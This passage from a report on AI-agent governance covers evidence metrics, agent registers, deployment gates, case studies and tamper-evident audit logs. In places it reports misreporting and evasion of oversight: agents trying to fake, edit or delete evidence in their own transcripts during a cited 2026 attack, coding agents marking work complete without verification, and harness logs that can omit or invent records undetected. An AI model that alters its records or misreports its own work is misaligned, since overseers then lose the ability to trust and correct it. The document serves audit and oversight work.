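Government bodies have measured part of this lag before, at the same agency. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of how quickly Services Australia told the privacy regulator about data breaches. Of 165 breaches it reported between 2018–19 and 2024–25, 117 (71%) reached the regulator 50 or more days after the agency became aware of them. The auditors counted from when the agency became aware of a breach, and reporting deadlines under the AI Act and APRA's rules also run from awareness.

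A limit written for AI incidents may follow. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November the Australian government accepted every recommendation of a review prompted by the breach, including one that AI companies be required to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and for now companies can decide whether to tell the affected organisation. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) adds that the review asks officials to consider time-bound reporting but sets no rule or start date.

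### Freshness

*Freshness = live agents whose current version has been through the required test ÷ all live agents*

The insurer needs a history of material changes, including any that its suppliers make, and a test record that names the version tested. Dates alone can mislead. If a test starts on Monday, the agent changes on Tuesday and the tester signs her report on Thursday, the report is newer than the change but describes the old version.

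If the insurer tests an agent every quarter but changes it every week, it has evidence about the live version for at most about one week in thirteen, or 8% of the time. That assumes the tester examines a new version on the day of its release. Her evidence then describes the live agent for seven days and a retired version for the other twelve weeks of the quarter. If the test starts in midweek and takes two days, very little of the week is left when it ends.

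When each test coincides with a release, the share of time that the evidence is fresh equals the interval between changes divided by the interval between tests. Evidence for the payment agent that changes every fortnight would be fresh for about 15% of the quarter. Testing the agent that changes weekly once a month would raise its share only to about 23%.

Tests that start when something changes keep evidence fresh for much more of the time. If every weekly release triggers a test that takes two days, the agent's evidence is fresh for five days in seven. To reach 90%, the result has to arrive within about 17 hours of the release. Even checks on single tasks can lapse. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) estimates that 23.4% of code-editing episodes in 45 coding-agent sessions ended with no independent verification after the last edit.

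The choice of day can make freshness look far better than it is. An insurer with 200 agents that all change weekly could test them all in the first week of the quarter, count on the Friday and report close to 100%. Two weeks later, with no further tests, the figure would be zero. Averaging over every day of the quarter prevents this. It doesn't stop a product team from calling a change immaterial, so that the agent still counts as fresh without a new test, or from running a trivial test after each release. Someone outside the team has to check a sample of the "immaterial" changes and the contents of the tests.

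### Assurance backlog

*Backlog this week = backlog last week + material changes released − material changes reviewed*

Suppose a firm releases 120 material changes a week and its second line can review 90. The backlog grows by 30 a week, so if it starts at zero it reaches 300 after ten weeks, which is more than three weeks' work for the second line. To clear it in the next ten weeks without slowing releases, the firm would have to raise its review capacity to 150 a week.

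The order of review matters as much as the total. If the 120 changes come from 120 agents that each change once a week, and reviewers take the oldest change first, the queue holds 90 changes, a full week's work, by the end of the third week. From then on, the firm has replaced each version by the time a reviewer reaches it, so the second line still completes 90 reviews a week but none of them covers a version still in use.

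If reviewers took the newest change first, they could keep as many as 75% of the live versions reviewed, but they would never examine a quarter of all changes. The backlog after ten weeks is 300 either way. Ranking changes by the harm they could do is more sensible than either order, and the firm should then report the age of the oldest high-risk change alongside the total backlog.

To calculate the backlog, the firm needs a complete list of releases and the date each review was finished. Teams can shrink the backlog by bundling four changes into one release or by removing changes whose versions are no longer live. In the newest-first example, removing those changes would cut the backlog from 300 to 30, although 270 versions would have run for a week each without review. Reviewers could stop the backlog growing by spending a quarter less time on each change. Nobody could tell from the backlog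 alone whether they had better tools or were rubber-stamping, which is one reason to watch how often they overrule what they review.

### Coverage

*Coverage = live agents (or actions) with the required evidence ÷ all live agents (or actions)*

The insurer should calculate both versions. If 95 of its 100 agents have the required evidence but the other five make most of the payments, coverage is high by agent and low by action.

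The denominator causes most of the trouble. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, gives a formula for events that a firm has decided it must always record, such as approvals and privileged tool calls:

*C = M ÷ N<sub>expected</sub>*

M is the number of expected events with at least one validated record, and duplicate records count once. N is the number of events that should have occurred according to a source independent of the evidence log, such as a workflow specification. If a firm takes N from the log itself, events with no record are missing from both M and N, so M/N does not reveal the gap.

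Suppose the insurer's bank statement lists 2,000 payments on a Tuesday and its evidence store holds a completed check for 1,940 of them, so coverage is 97%. If the insurer had counted only the payments in the evidence store, it would have missed the other 60 and reported 100%. The auditor who reconciled her list of payments with the bank statements was guarding against the same mistake.

Even with a good denominator, a score of 100% means only that every expected event has a record. An agent could still have acted through a route that nobody thought to list. Counting agents is harder than counting payments, because agents have no equivalent of a bank statement to check the count against. Bills from model suppliers may reveal some unregistered agents. Brömme, an independent researcher, offers the formula in a conceptual working paper and has not tested it on a running system.

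### Can an auditor reach a verdict?

An organisation may have a record of every action and still be unable to tell whether any of them broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for this problem, based on what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and some assurance that nobody has altered the record.

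Their action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of policy-relevant steps, such as tool calls, database queries and approvals, for which the record preserves at least one detail. A companion measure, record fidelity, is the average share of necessary details preserved for each recorded step. An auditor might need five details about each of the insurer's payments: the tool name, amount, payee, invoice and approval. If the log notes every payment but keeps only the tool name, ACR is 100% and fidelity is 20%.

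The structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) is the share of a firm's machine-checkable rules for which the record shows whether the agent complied. One such rule might be that a payment above £5,000 needs prior approval. A rule counts towards the share whether the agent complied with it or violated it, as long as the record settles which.

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable if a detail it depends on is missing from every relevant step, however many events the firm logs. Suppose three of the insurer's ten rules require the approver's identity, which its log omits. The insurer's SPDR is then 70%. Logging ten times as many events would not change that, but adding the approver's identity to the log would raise it to 100%.

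The paper combines seven measures into a test of whether an agent run is auditable. The firm sets a threshold for each measure, and the run must meet all seven, so a strong score on one cannot make up for a weak score on another.

| Measure | What it counts | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate (ACR) | Relevant steps that appear in the record | At or above threshold |
| Record fidelity | Necessary details that survive for each recorded step | At or above threshold |
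| Lifecycle phase coverage | Phases of the run, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows | At or above threshold |
| Gap burden | Total length of the phases missing from the record | At or below threshold |
| Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Rules on which the record allows a verdict | At or above threshold |
| Attribution completeness | Relevant steps with a full chain of responsibility | At or above threshold |
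| Integrity strength | Protection against tampering, from none to digital signatures | At or above threshold |

The test does not consider how quickly violations are found. The paper defines audit detection latency, the delay between a violation and its determination, but only as a diagnostic figure, so a system can pass even if violations take months to surface. By the formal definition, the delay also ends when someone *could* determine the violation from the record, whether or not anyone has looked. If OpenAI's June records were good enough to reveal the Medicare breach, the latency by that definition was close to zero, although OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach. A firm that adopts the test therefore has to measure evidence lag separately.

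Firms can also game the scores. SPDR gives every rule equal weight, so the insurer could raise its score from 70% to 90% by adding 20 trivial rules that it can already settle from its log. By convention, SPDR is 100% for a firm with no machine-checkable rules. ACR depends on which steps the firm calls policy-relevant, and a shorter list is easier to cover.

### What the experiments found

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of experiments, all using tools that members of the team built.

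Agent Audit, a code scanner, reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, in six open-source agent projects. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. The paper treats these weaknesses as indirect evidence, on the grounds that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. Scanner findings need checking, however. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic triage set aside 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants by design. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but only 134 of their 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

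The experiments on running agents are more useful to a firm. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is small next to the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. This is decent evidence that firms don't need to leave actions unrecorded for the sake of speed. The false alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. At 2,000 payments a day, with one call each, the insurer would have about 24 good payments flagged every day. The attack results are also weak evidence of how well Aegis would block attacks outside the curated set.

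In the remaining experiments, the researchers tried to identify which agent had done what without the ordinary logs. Their method hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes, so an auditor with the right key can tell which agent produced which passage. With groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a separate test with all agent identifiers removed, its score fell to between 21% and 25%, while the alternatives scored about 4% at most. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the alternatives' much lower scores suggest that the test used a stricter measure. The method can't check compliance or repair an altered record, so it is a last resort.

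The team did not run the whole seven-part test on a live system, and all the evidence comes from open-source projects, not from banks or insurers. The paper states that it offers no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds, which probably depend on a firm's risks, regulators and policies.

A second-line manager who wants a number for Friday's release will therefore not find one there, but she can work out how many missing records a proposed percentage would allow before accepting it. Even an ACR of 99% could leave 20 of 2,000 daily payments with no record, or about 5,000 in a working year.

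### When complete evidence describes a bad control

SPDR counts a rule as decided whether the verdict is "complied" or "violated". An agent whose log proves that it broke every rule would therefore score 100% and could pass the full auditability test. This is reasonable for a measure of evidence, but a board that sees the score on a dashboard may mistake it for a measure of safety.

A badly designed control can also pass every test that its owners set. Suppose the insurer's agent looks for duplicate invoices by comparing invoice numbers. If a garage bills the same repair twice under different numbers, the insurer pays both invoices. The log is complete, the current version has been recently tested and the backlog is empty. Every record correctly shows that the invoice number was new, but nobody tested whether the repair had already been billed.

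The insurer needs to count what went wrong as well as what it recorded. To estimate its error rate, it should have people rework a sample of payments from the original documents, including payments that passed every automated check. It can measure customer harm by tracking money owed back to customers, repairs delayed by wrong decisions and complaints it upheld. It should also count failed controls (cases that a control should have stopped but didn't) and record who discovered each one. If garages and customers find most of the failures, the insurer's own checks are not working well, even if its coverage is high.

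Outcome figures also have weaknesses. Complaints arrive weeks after the mistake, and serious failures may be too rare to show a trend. A falling error count can also mean that detection has stopped working, as with the dashboard that stopped showing errors once the agent began correcting account numbers by itself. Error counts are easier to interpret when the report also gives the number of payments checked. If the insurer checked all 2,000 payments in a day, it would expect about ten errors at its usual rate of one in 200. If it checked only 100, ten errors would be alarming because they would be 20 times the usual rate.

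The insurer can also use outcome figures to set the limit on lag that its regulators leave open. The number of wrong payments it makes before anyone knows is roughly its daily payments times the error rate times the lag in days. At 2,000 payments a day and one error in 200, that is ten wrong payments for each day of lag, or £32,000 if the average payment is £3,200. A board willing to risk £100,000 would need usable evidence within about three working days. But if a bad release pushed the error rate to 5%, the insurer would lose that much in under a third of a day. It should therefore base the limit on the error rate of a plausible bad release rather than that of an ordinary week.

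## Registering agents and approving changes before release

A limit based on a plausible bad release is useful only if the firm can tell which release is running. The firm therefore needs a register that lists every live agent, with the facts an independent person would need to judge it. It also needs a release process that tests and approves each change and updates the register when the change goes live.

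### What belongs in the register

The entry for the insurer's payment agent might look like this. The last column gives a second source to check each fact against, because a register that nobody checks soon stops matching the systems it describes.

| Field | Entry | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of motor payments | Staff directory |
| Purpose | Pays garages for approved repairs, up to £5,000 | Approved business case |
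| Permissions | Reads claims and enters payments, cannot approve repairs | Access-control system |
| Tools | Claims database, invoice reader, payment system | Log of tool calls |
| Version | 14 | Files on the live servers |
| Last test | Version 14, passed on 3 June | Test system |

Forvis Mazars' *Scaling agentic AI* recommends naming the people who approve an agent's access, oversee its performance, sign off major changes and step in when something goes wrong. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of a staff member's login or a shared account. If the payment agent used the clerk's login, the log could not show which of them had entered a payment. Separate identities also help the insurer find unregistered agents. It can compare its register with the list of identities that have access to the payment system, and any identity without an entry is an agent (or something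 else) that nobody registered. The comparison misses agents that run under an employee's own account.

Gaps in the register make coverage figures false. Suppose it lists 100 agents and 95 of them have the required evidence, so the insurer reports 95% coverage in good faith. A search then finds 25 unregistered agents with no evidence, which lowers true coverage to 76%. It also finds that developers have changed 20 of the 95 since their last test without updating the register. Only 75 of the 125 live agents, or 60%, have evidence for the version now running.

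A register that people fill in by hand will always have some of these errors. The insurer can avoid many of them by having the release process write the entry, so that an agent cannot go live without one.

### One release, step by step

Suppose small garages keep sending photographs of their invoices, and the insurer wants the agent to accept them. The agent would need a new tool, an image reader.

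| Step | What happens | Evidence left |
|---|---|---|
| Change proposed | A developer asks to add the image reader | The request, with author, date, reason and files affected |
| Materiality judged | Someone outside the product team rules that the new tool could alter behaviour | The ruling and the rule applied |
| Tests run | The test system puts version 15 through 600 old invoices, many of them photographed | A result for each invoice, tied to version 15 |
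| Approval recorded | A second-line reviewer approves, with a £1,000 cap on photographed invoices | Name, time, version and conditions |
| Deployment gate | Software checks that the release matches the version tested and approved | A pass, or a block with the reason |
| Monitoring switched on | Staff trigger a false alarm before the first real payment | Proof that the alert reached the person on duty |
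| Rollback available | Operations staff restore version 14 in a test copy | The result, and how long it took |

Judging whether a change is material is the step most open to argument. Forvis Mazars calls for review, testing and re-approval of changes to models, tools, workflows, prompts and connected systems. Applied literally, this would put a reworded greeting through the same review as a new model. An organisation could avoid this by running the automated tests on every change and using the materiality ruling only to decide how much human attention the change gets. The insurer might treat any new model, tool or permission as material, but a change of wording only if it alters the agent's answers in the tests.

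The number of test cases limits what a pass can prove. If version 15 handles 600 invoices without a mistake, the insurer can be 95% confident that the version's error rate is below 0.5%. With only 40 invoices, it can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 7%. Both figures assume that the test invoices resemble the ones garages will send next month, which is doubtful for photographs because the insurer has seen so few.

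A deployment gate is an automated check that blocks a release until the required approvals and tests are on record. It can match evidence to a version using a fingerprint, a short code computed from the agent's files that changes if any character changes. If a developer edits the instructions after the tests, the fingerprints differ and the gate blocks the release. Khan and Kumar K S describe a similar design from 2026, Proof-or-Stop, in which a coding agent's work cannot count as tested or ready to merge without fresh, machine-checkable evidence about that exact state of the code. A fingerprint doesn't cover a model that runs on a supplier's computers, since the supplier can change the model without touching the insurer's files.

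The gate also needs an emergency route. If the agent starts paying the wrong garages overnight, staff must be able to release a fix without waiting for the second line. The insurer can require two people to sign off each override and set a deadline for completing the missing tests. The share of releases that use this route is worth reporting to the board, because a gate that teams override every week provides little control.

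Rollback has limits as well. Restoring version 14 stops further mistakes by version 15, but it doesn't recover money already paid.

### Knight Capital's missing second check

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a faulty release of its automated trading software, which did not use an AI agent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

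Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. To join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the switch that had turned Power Peg on.

Knight began copying the new code to the router's eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check.

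When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was filled, without retesting the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced some 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

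The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a "simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and prevented the disaster. A gate that checked only for tests and approvals might well have passed this release, because the immediate fault was that the technician had missed a server when copying the code. The firm therefore also needs to compare every live server with the approved version after the release. This comparison is the second source for the "version" field in the insurer's register.

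Knight had evidence of the fault before the market opened at 9.30. From about 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The insurer's false alarm before release can show whether anyone would read a real alert.

The rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which restored a version that was safe only as long as nothing used the old switch. Customers' orders were now using it, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too.

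Knight's paperwork had similar gaps. Its written description of its trading systems and controls left out a trading desk until July 2012, nearly a year after the rule requiring the description took effect. Reviewers had to find and correct such omissions before they could evaluate anything. Knight's first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied.

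Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets. The firm neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, and no court tested the claim that a second check would have prevented the loss. The claim is plausible, though, because anyone who looked at the eighth server could have seen that the code was missing. The case is a weaker guide to faults that are hard to see. Knight's staff noticed a huge position building up within minutes of the market opening, whereas an agent that overpays one garage in 50 would produce payments that look much like the others.

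### Deloitte's plan to automate the second line

The insurer's release involved a reviewer, someone to judge materiality and several operations staff. A bank with thousands of agents might have to repeat that process hundreds of times a week. Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* describes a design in which software does most of the judging.

The design depends on a structured record for each agent and its use, which Deloitte calls the Specification. It covers the business process, technology, data, risks and controls, and every decision with the reasons for it. People and programs can both read it, and the bank keeps it up to date for as long as the agent runs. It serves as a register entry and contains the complete approval file.

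Software agents then work on this record. Guidance Agents help the owner fill it in. Second-line Risk Agents, each covering one type of risk, rate the risk before any controls are applied. Control Design Agents help the owner choose controls, and Risk Agents judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They settle most cases and escalate those above set thresholds to human reviewers. After approval, the release software checks that the approval exists, sets up logging and monitoring, and registers the agent. When the Specification changes, the Risk Agents can reassess it. An agent built on a platform the bank has already assessed inherits the platform's results.

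Deloitte would keep people responsible for very high-risk cases, the Risk Agents' decisions and each agent in use. It would also leave independent assurance to people "for now".

Part of the plan is easy to try without new software. Deloitte suggests checking whether human reviewers can reach a decision from the Specification alone, without going back to the owner. If they can't, a Risk Agent couldn't either. A bank could run this check on 20 recent approvals in a week.

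Deloitte reports no pilot, error rate or comparison of Risk Agents with human reviewers, so its promise of "high-confidence decisions" is a design goal. Deloitte also advises banks on this kind of programme, so it has a commercial interest in their starting one.

The larger worry is that the assessment may not be independent. In Deloitte's design, the Guidance Agent takes its questions from the Risk Agents and helps the owner answer them. This should produce complete records, but it also coaches the owner on how to satisfy the assessor. The Risk Agent reads the Specification, so it can approve an accurate-sounding description of an agent that behaves differently.

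The separation would be weaker still if the agents shared a language model. The insurer's duplicate-invoice control, for example, misses a repair billed twice under different invoice numbers. If a Control Design Agent proposed that control, a Risk Agent built on the same model might find it adequate for the same reasons. Risk Agents must also go through Deloitte's process, with their own Specifications. People would have to assess the first Risk Agents, but the design does not clearly prevent Risk Agents from assessing later ones.

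A bank could reduce these problems by giving the second line sole control of the Risk Agents' methods and versions, and by building the agents on a different supplier's model. Staff should also decide a sample of cases themselves, without seeing the Risk Agents' answers, though a small sample can easily miss errors. If Risk Agents approve 900 changes and 2% of those approvals are wrong, a random check of 50 has more than a one in three chance of finding none of the 18 bad approvals. Staff would learn more by also submitting Specifications with known faults and counting how many the Risk Agents approve.

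### Is manual review the bottleneck?

Deloitte claims that banks wanting thousands or tens of thousands of agents must automate much of their governance, or governance will become the main obstacle to growth. *The FCA is not slowing your AI down*, an article on the website of the trade body UK Finance, instead blames the way banks have designed their governance, with quarterly sign-offs and hand-written documents meant for models that rarely changed. Simon Axon of Teradata, a data and analytics company, wrote the article, and UK Finance states that the opinions are his own.

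Axon's example is an unnamed UK bank that used language models to sort customer complaints and continuously monitored their output against set thresholds. When the bank wanted to expand the system, it already had the evidence it needed, and approval came faster than for any previous deployment. Axon gives no figures, and a bank may find it easier to approve expanding a familiar system than introducing a new one.

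Both authors work for companies that could sell the remedy, and both want systems to produce evidence automatically. They disagree on whether software should also make the approval decision. The answer probably depends on scale. Suppose a second line completes 90 reviews a week and spends 70% of its time collecting documents. If the evidence arrived automatically, the same staff could complete 300, more than enough for a firm that makes 120 material changes a week. A bank with 2,000 agents that each change every fortnight makes 1,000 changes a week. Better-designed governance would help that bank a great deal, but 300 reviews a week would still leave most of its changes unreviewed.

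*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar case at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

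Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline, according to He and colleagues' analysis of the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Their main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46, and the rest of the rise would have happened anyway or had other causes. But reviewers had to handle the whole increase. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

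| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Throughout, about half of pull requests received an approval without comment. A deployment gate that checked only for approval would have treated these the same as pull requests a reviewer had discussed in detail.

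The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, slow-building defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study is therefore good evidence that review can become the bottleneck and that a company under pressure will route work around its reviewers, but weaker evidence that doing so is safe.

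The study also covers only one company, which sells software to businesses, placed no limits on AI spending and wanted the change to succeed. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the comparison isn't randomised, and the researchers describe their estimates as an upper bound. A pull request is also smaller than a material change to a bank's agent, and a regulated firm might not be allowed to let human review shrink this way.

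Evidence from other organisations is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, in public code from 224 organisations, humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI for open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Volunteers run many such projects, so their practice is a poor guide to what a bank would tolerate.

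Changes can also reach a reviewer without having passed any check. Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended unverified (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). They also found that, of 322 tasks a coding agent had marked as complete after making edits, 186 (58%) had no check between the edit and the "completed" label. A gate should not accept an agent's statement that it has finished as a test result.

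The 45 sessions came from one developer using one product, VS Code Copilot. A set of rules classified the episodes, and one author audited the rules. An early version put the unverified share at 42% because it missed some of the ways the agent checked its own work. The developer may also have tested code by hand outside the agent, which the records wouldn't show. The prototype can also overstate verification, because it records that a check ran but not whether it passed. A failed test therefore counts as verification, and a gate that relied on this record would release the failed code.

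### Changes authorised in advance

A firm with too many changes for its reviewers can also have them approve a type of change once, along with the tests each such change must pass. Medical regulation has the most developed version of this approach. In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled device may need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant update. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the maker can instead submit a plan for future changes with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission each time.

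A plan describes the specific modifications, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their benefits and risks. The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance divides the method into managing data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and updating devices in use. The guidance is not binding, and a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law. Lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still need a new submission.

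For example, the maker of software that helps doctors judge photographs of skin lesions might plan to retrain it on images from two more types of camera. The maker might promise to release the new version only if it still catches at least 95% of melanomas in a fixed set of test images. The FDA can assess this plan before the new version exists, because the input, the output and the pass mark all stay the same.

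The EU has a comparable but narrower provision. Paragraph 4 of the AI Act's *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, exempts changes set out in advance from a new assessment only if the system continues to learn after release and the provider has described the changes in its technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, which helps to interpret the article, describes this learning as automatic adaptation of how a system carries out its functions. Under the recital, a new software architecture or a new purpose calls for a new assessment.

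A bank that replaces its lending agent's model every fortnight may therefore fall outside the exception, because a system updated through planned releases is not obviously one that "continues to learn". The Digital Omnibus has also amended Article 43, but the Commission's page still shows the older wording, so a bank should check the current law before relying on paragraph 4. The FDA reviews and authorises a device maker's plan, whereas a bank that builds a lending system assesses its own.

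Open-ended agents fit both schemes badly. The skin software takes a picture and returns a judgement, but an agent chooses its own sequence of actions. With five tools and ten steps there are nearly 10 million possible sequences, and a sixth tool raises the number to about 60 million. Most would never occur, but nobody can list in advance the ones that will, or set a pass mark for each. A plan worded "we will add tools as needed and test them" would authorise almost anything.

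Narrower updates to an agent can still be approved in advance. The insurer's second line might do this for any update that only teaches the payment agent to read new invoice layouts, provided it passes the 600-invoice test and leaves the tools, permissions and payment limits unchanged. The deployment gate can enforce those conditions automatically. It should compare each new version with the one the reviewers originally approved. If each release may instead be 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, 26 releases in a year could raise the error rate from 0.5% to 3.1%. The image reader would fall outside a plan like this and still go to a reviewer. But if such plans covered 80 of a firm's 120 weekly changes, the second line would have 40 left to review, within its capacity of 90.

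## Recording what agents do

A deployment gate can show that reviewers approved version 9 of an agent, but it does not record what version 9 then did for each customer. An auditor therefore also needs a record of the agent's actions that is detailed enough to judge each one, and some reason to believe that nobody altered the record or left anything out.

### One change to a customer's policy

Suppose the insurer runs a second agent, which amends motor policies. A customer, Mrs Okafor, messages to ask for her 19-year-old son Daniel to be added as a driver. The agent reads her policy and his licence record and calculates a new yearly premium of £910, up from £480. The insurer's rules require a member of staff to approve any rise above £200, so the agent asks for approval and then changes the policy.

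| What to capture | Entry for this change | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Mrs Okafor's message, received at 10.02 | Whether the customer asked for this |
| Identity and authority | Policy agent, version 9, with permission to amend motor policies | Which version acted, and whether it was allowed to |
| Data read | Her policy and Daniel's licence record, as they stood at 10.03 | Whether the agent used the right facts |
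| Rule applied | Pricing rule 12, version 4 | Which rule was in force |
| Approval | R. Shah approved adding Daniel at £910, at 10.06 | Whether a person approved exactly this change |
| Tool call | The command to the policy system, with driver and price | What the agent actually sent |
| Result | The policy before and after | Whether the change took effect |

Some of these details disappear quickly. If Daniel's licence record gains a speeding conviction that afternoon, an auditor who looks it up in March will see a different record from the one the agent used. The insurer has to keep a copy of what the agent read, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

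*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list of eight fields for each action. The list separates the action the model proposed from the command that ran. If the agent proposes sending £910 and a fault in the connecting software sends £190, a single field would hide the fault. The list also includes the version of the agent's code and, where one agent delegates to another, which agent delegated and how much authority it passed on.

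Separate fields also make a log easier to search. The team planted a malicious instruction in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check on the action it caused. A plain text search returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry. The comparison somewhat overstates the design's advantage, because the team tested it against a basic text log and not a mature audit product.

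### What hashes, signatures and anchors prove

A deployment gate matches a release to its tests using a fingerprint called a hash. A firm can also compute a hash for each stored record to reveal later changes. The insurer has to write all its records in one fixed format first, since "£910" and "910.00" mean the same thing but produce different hashes. In a hash chain, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, so altering or removing an entry breaks the link to the next one.

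A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An external anchor is a copy of the latest hash that the firm stores with an outside service, such as a timestamping service or a public blockchain. Without an anchor, a firm that controls its own log could rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash.

Brömme's evidence model, published as a draft in September 2026, separates what each mechanism supports from what a reader must take on trust. The table lists the main entries.

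| Mechanism | What it supports | What the reader must trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record matches an earlier fingerprint | The firm kept the record and used a fixed format | Whether the record is true or complete |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | Only the right person could use the key | Whether the signer was honest or had authority |
| Sequence number | The order that the records declare | Someone controls the numbering, so gaps are visible | What caused what, and what happened in parallel |
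| External anchor | The fingerprint existed by a certain time | The outside service is independent and available | When the event itself happened |
| Recorded approval | Someone recorded a decision under a given policy | The approver's identity and role can be checked elsewhere | Whether the approver understood the decision or chose well |
| Logger | The event passed through the logging system | Nothing can silently bypass the logger | Whether the log holds every relevant event |

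In the model, a full evidence claim has six parts: the event, the property claimed, the mechanism, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat it guards against. For Shah's approval, the claim is that somebody recorded an approval, and the mechanism is a signed entry with a sequence reference and an anchored hash. The assumptions are that her key was valid, the logging worked, and the insurer still has the record of her role and version 4 of the rule. The limitation is that the claim does not establish that she had the authority to approve the change, or that £910 was the right price. The threat is that someone might later deny or alter the approval.

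Writing claims out like this is tedious, and a firm is unlikely to do it for each of thousands of actions. But it could do it once for each type of record, which would at least stop people from offering a valid signature as proof of a good decision.

The mechanisms work well within their limits. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. A hash chain alone caught 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the final entry, which has no later entry to reveal the change. Fingerprinting the events in batches of 100 caught these too. A log owner can also show two people different versions of the log. Only an external anchor exposed this, because each version was internally consistent.

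The anchor has to be out of the agent's reach. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as the reason. Roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part, and the independent investigators documented that agents tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in their own transcripts. If the only log is in the agents' environment, a misbehaving agent may be able to reach it.

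That paper proposes anchoring important events, such as approvals and calls to outside tools, one at a time, and routine messages in batches. Only hashes leave the firm. An anchor doesn't establish the order of events very precisely. When two agents act at almost the same moment, network delays and fees can determine whose hash reaches a blockchain first, so the firm has to number the events itself.

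Cost depends heavily on where the anchor goes. At one anchor per 100 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Recording and sealing each event added about 0.05 milliseconds. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on a neutral party. An insurer and its auditor can agree on a timestamping service, so most of the records discussed here probably don't need a blockchain.

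### Events that never reach the log

All the tampering in those tests happened after the recorder had stored an event. If the recorder never receives an event, there is no broken link to show that it is missing.

Software called a harness runs an agent's model, calls tools for it and usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by the harness itself. The researchers added a hash chain to one coding harness, then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it protected whatever the harness wrote.

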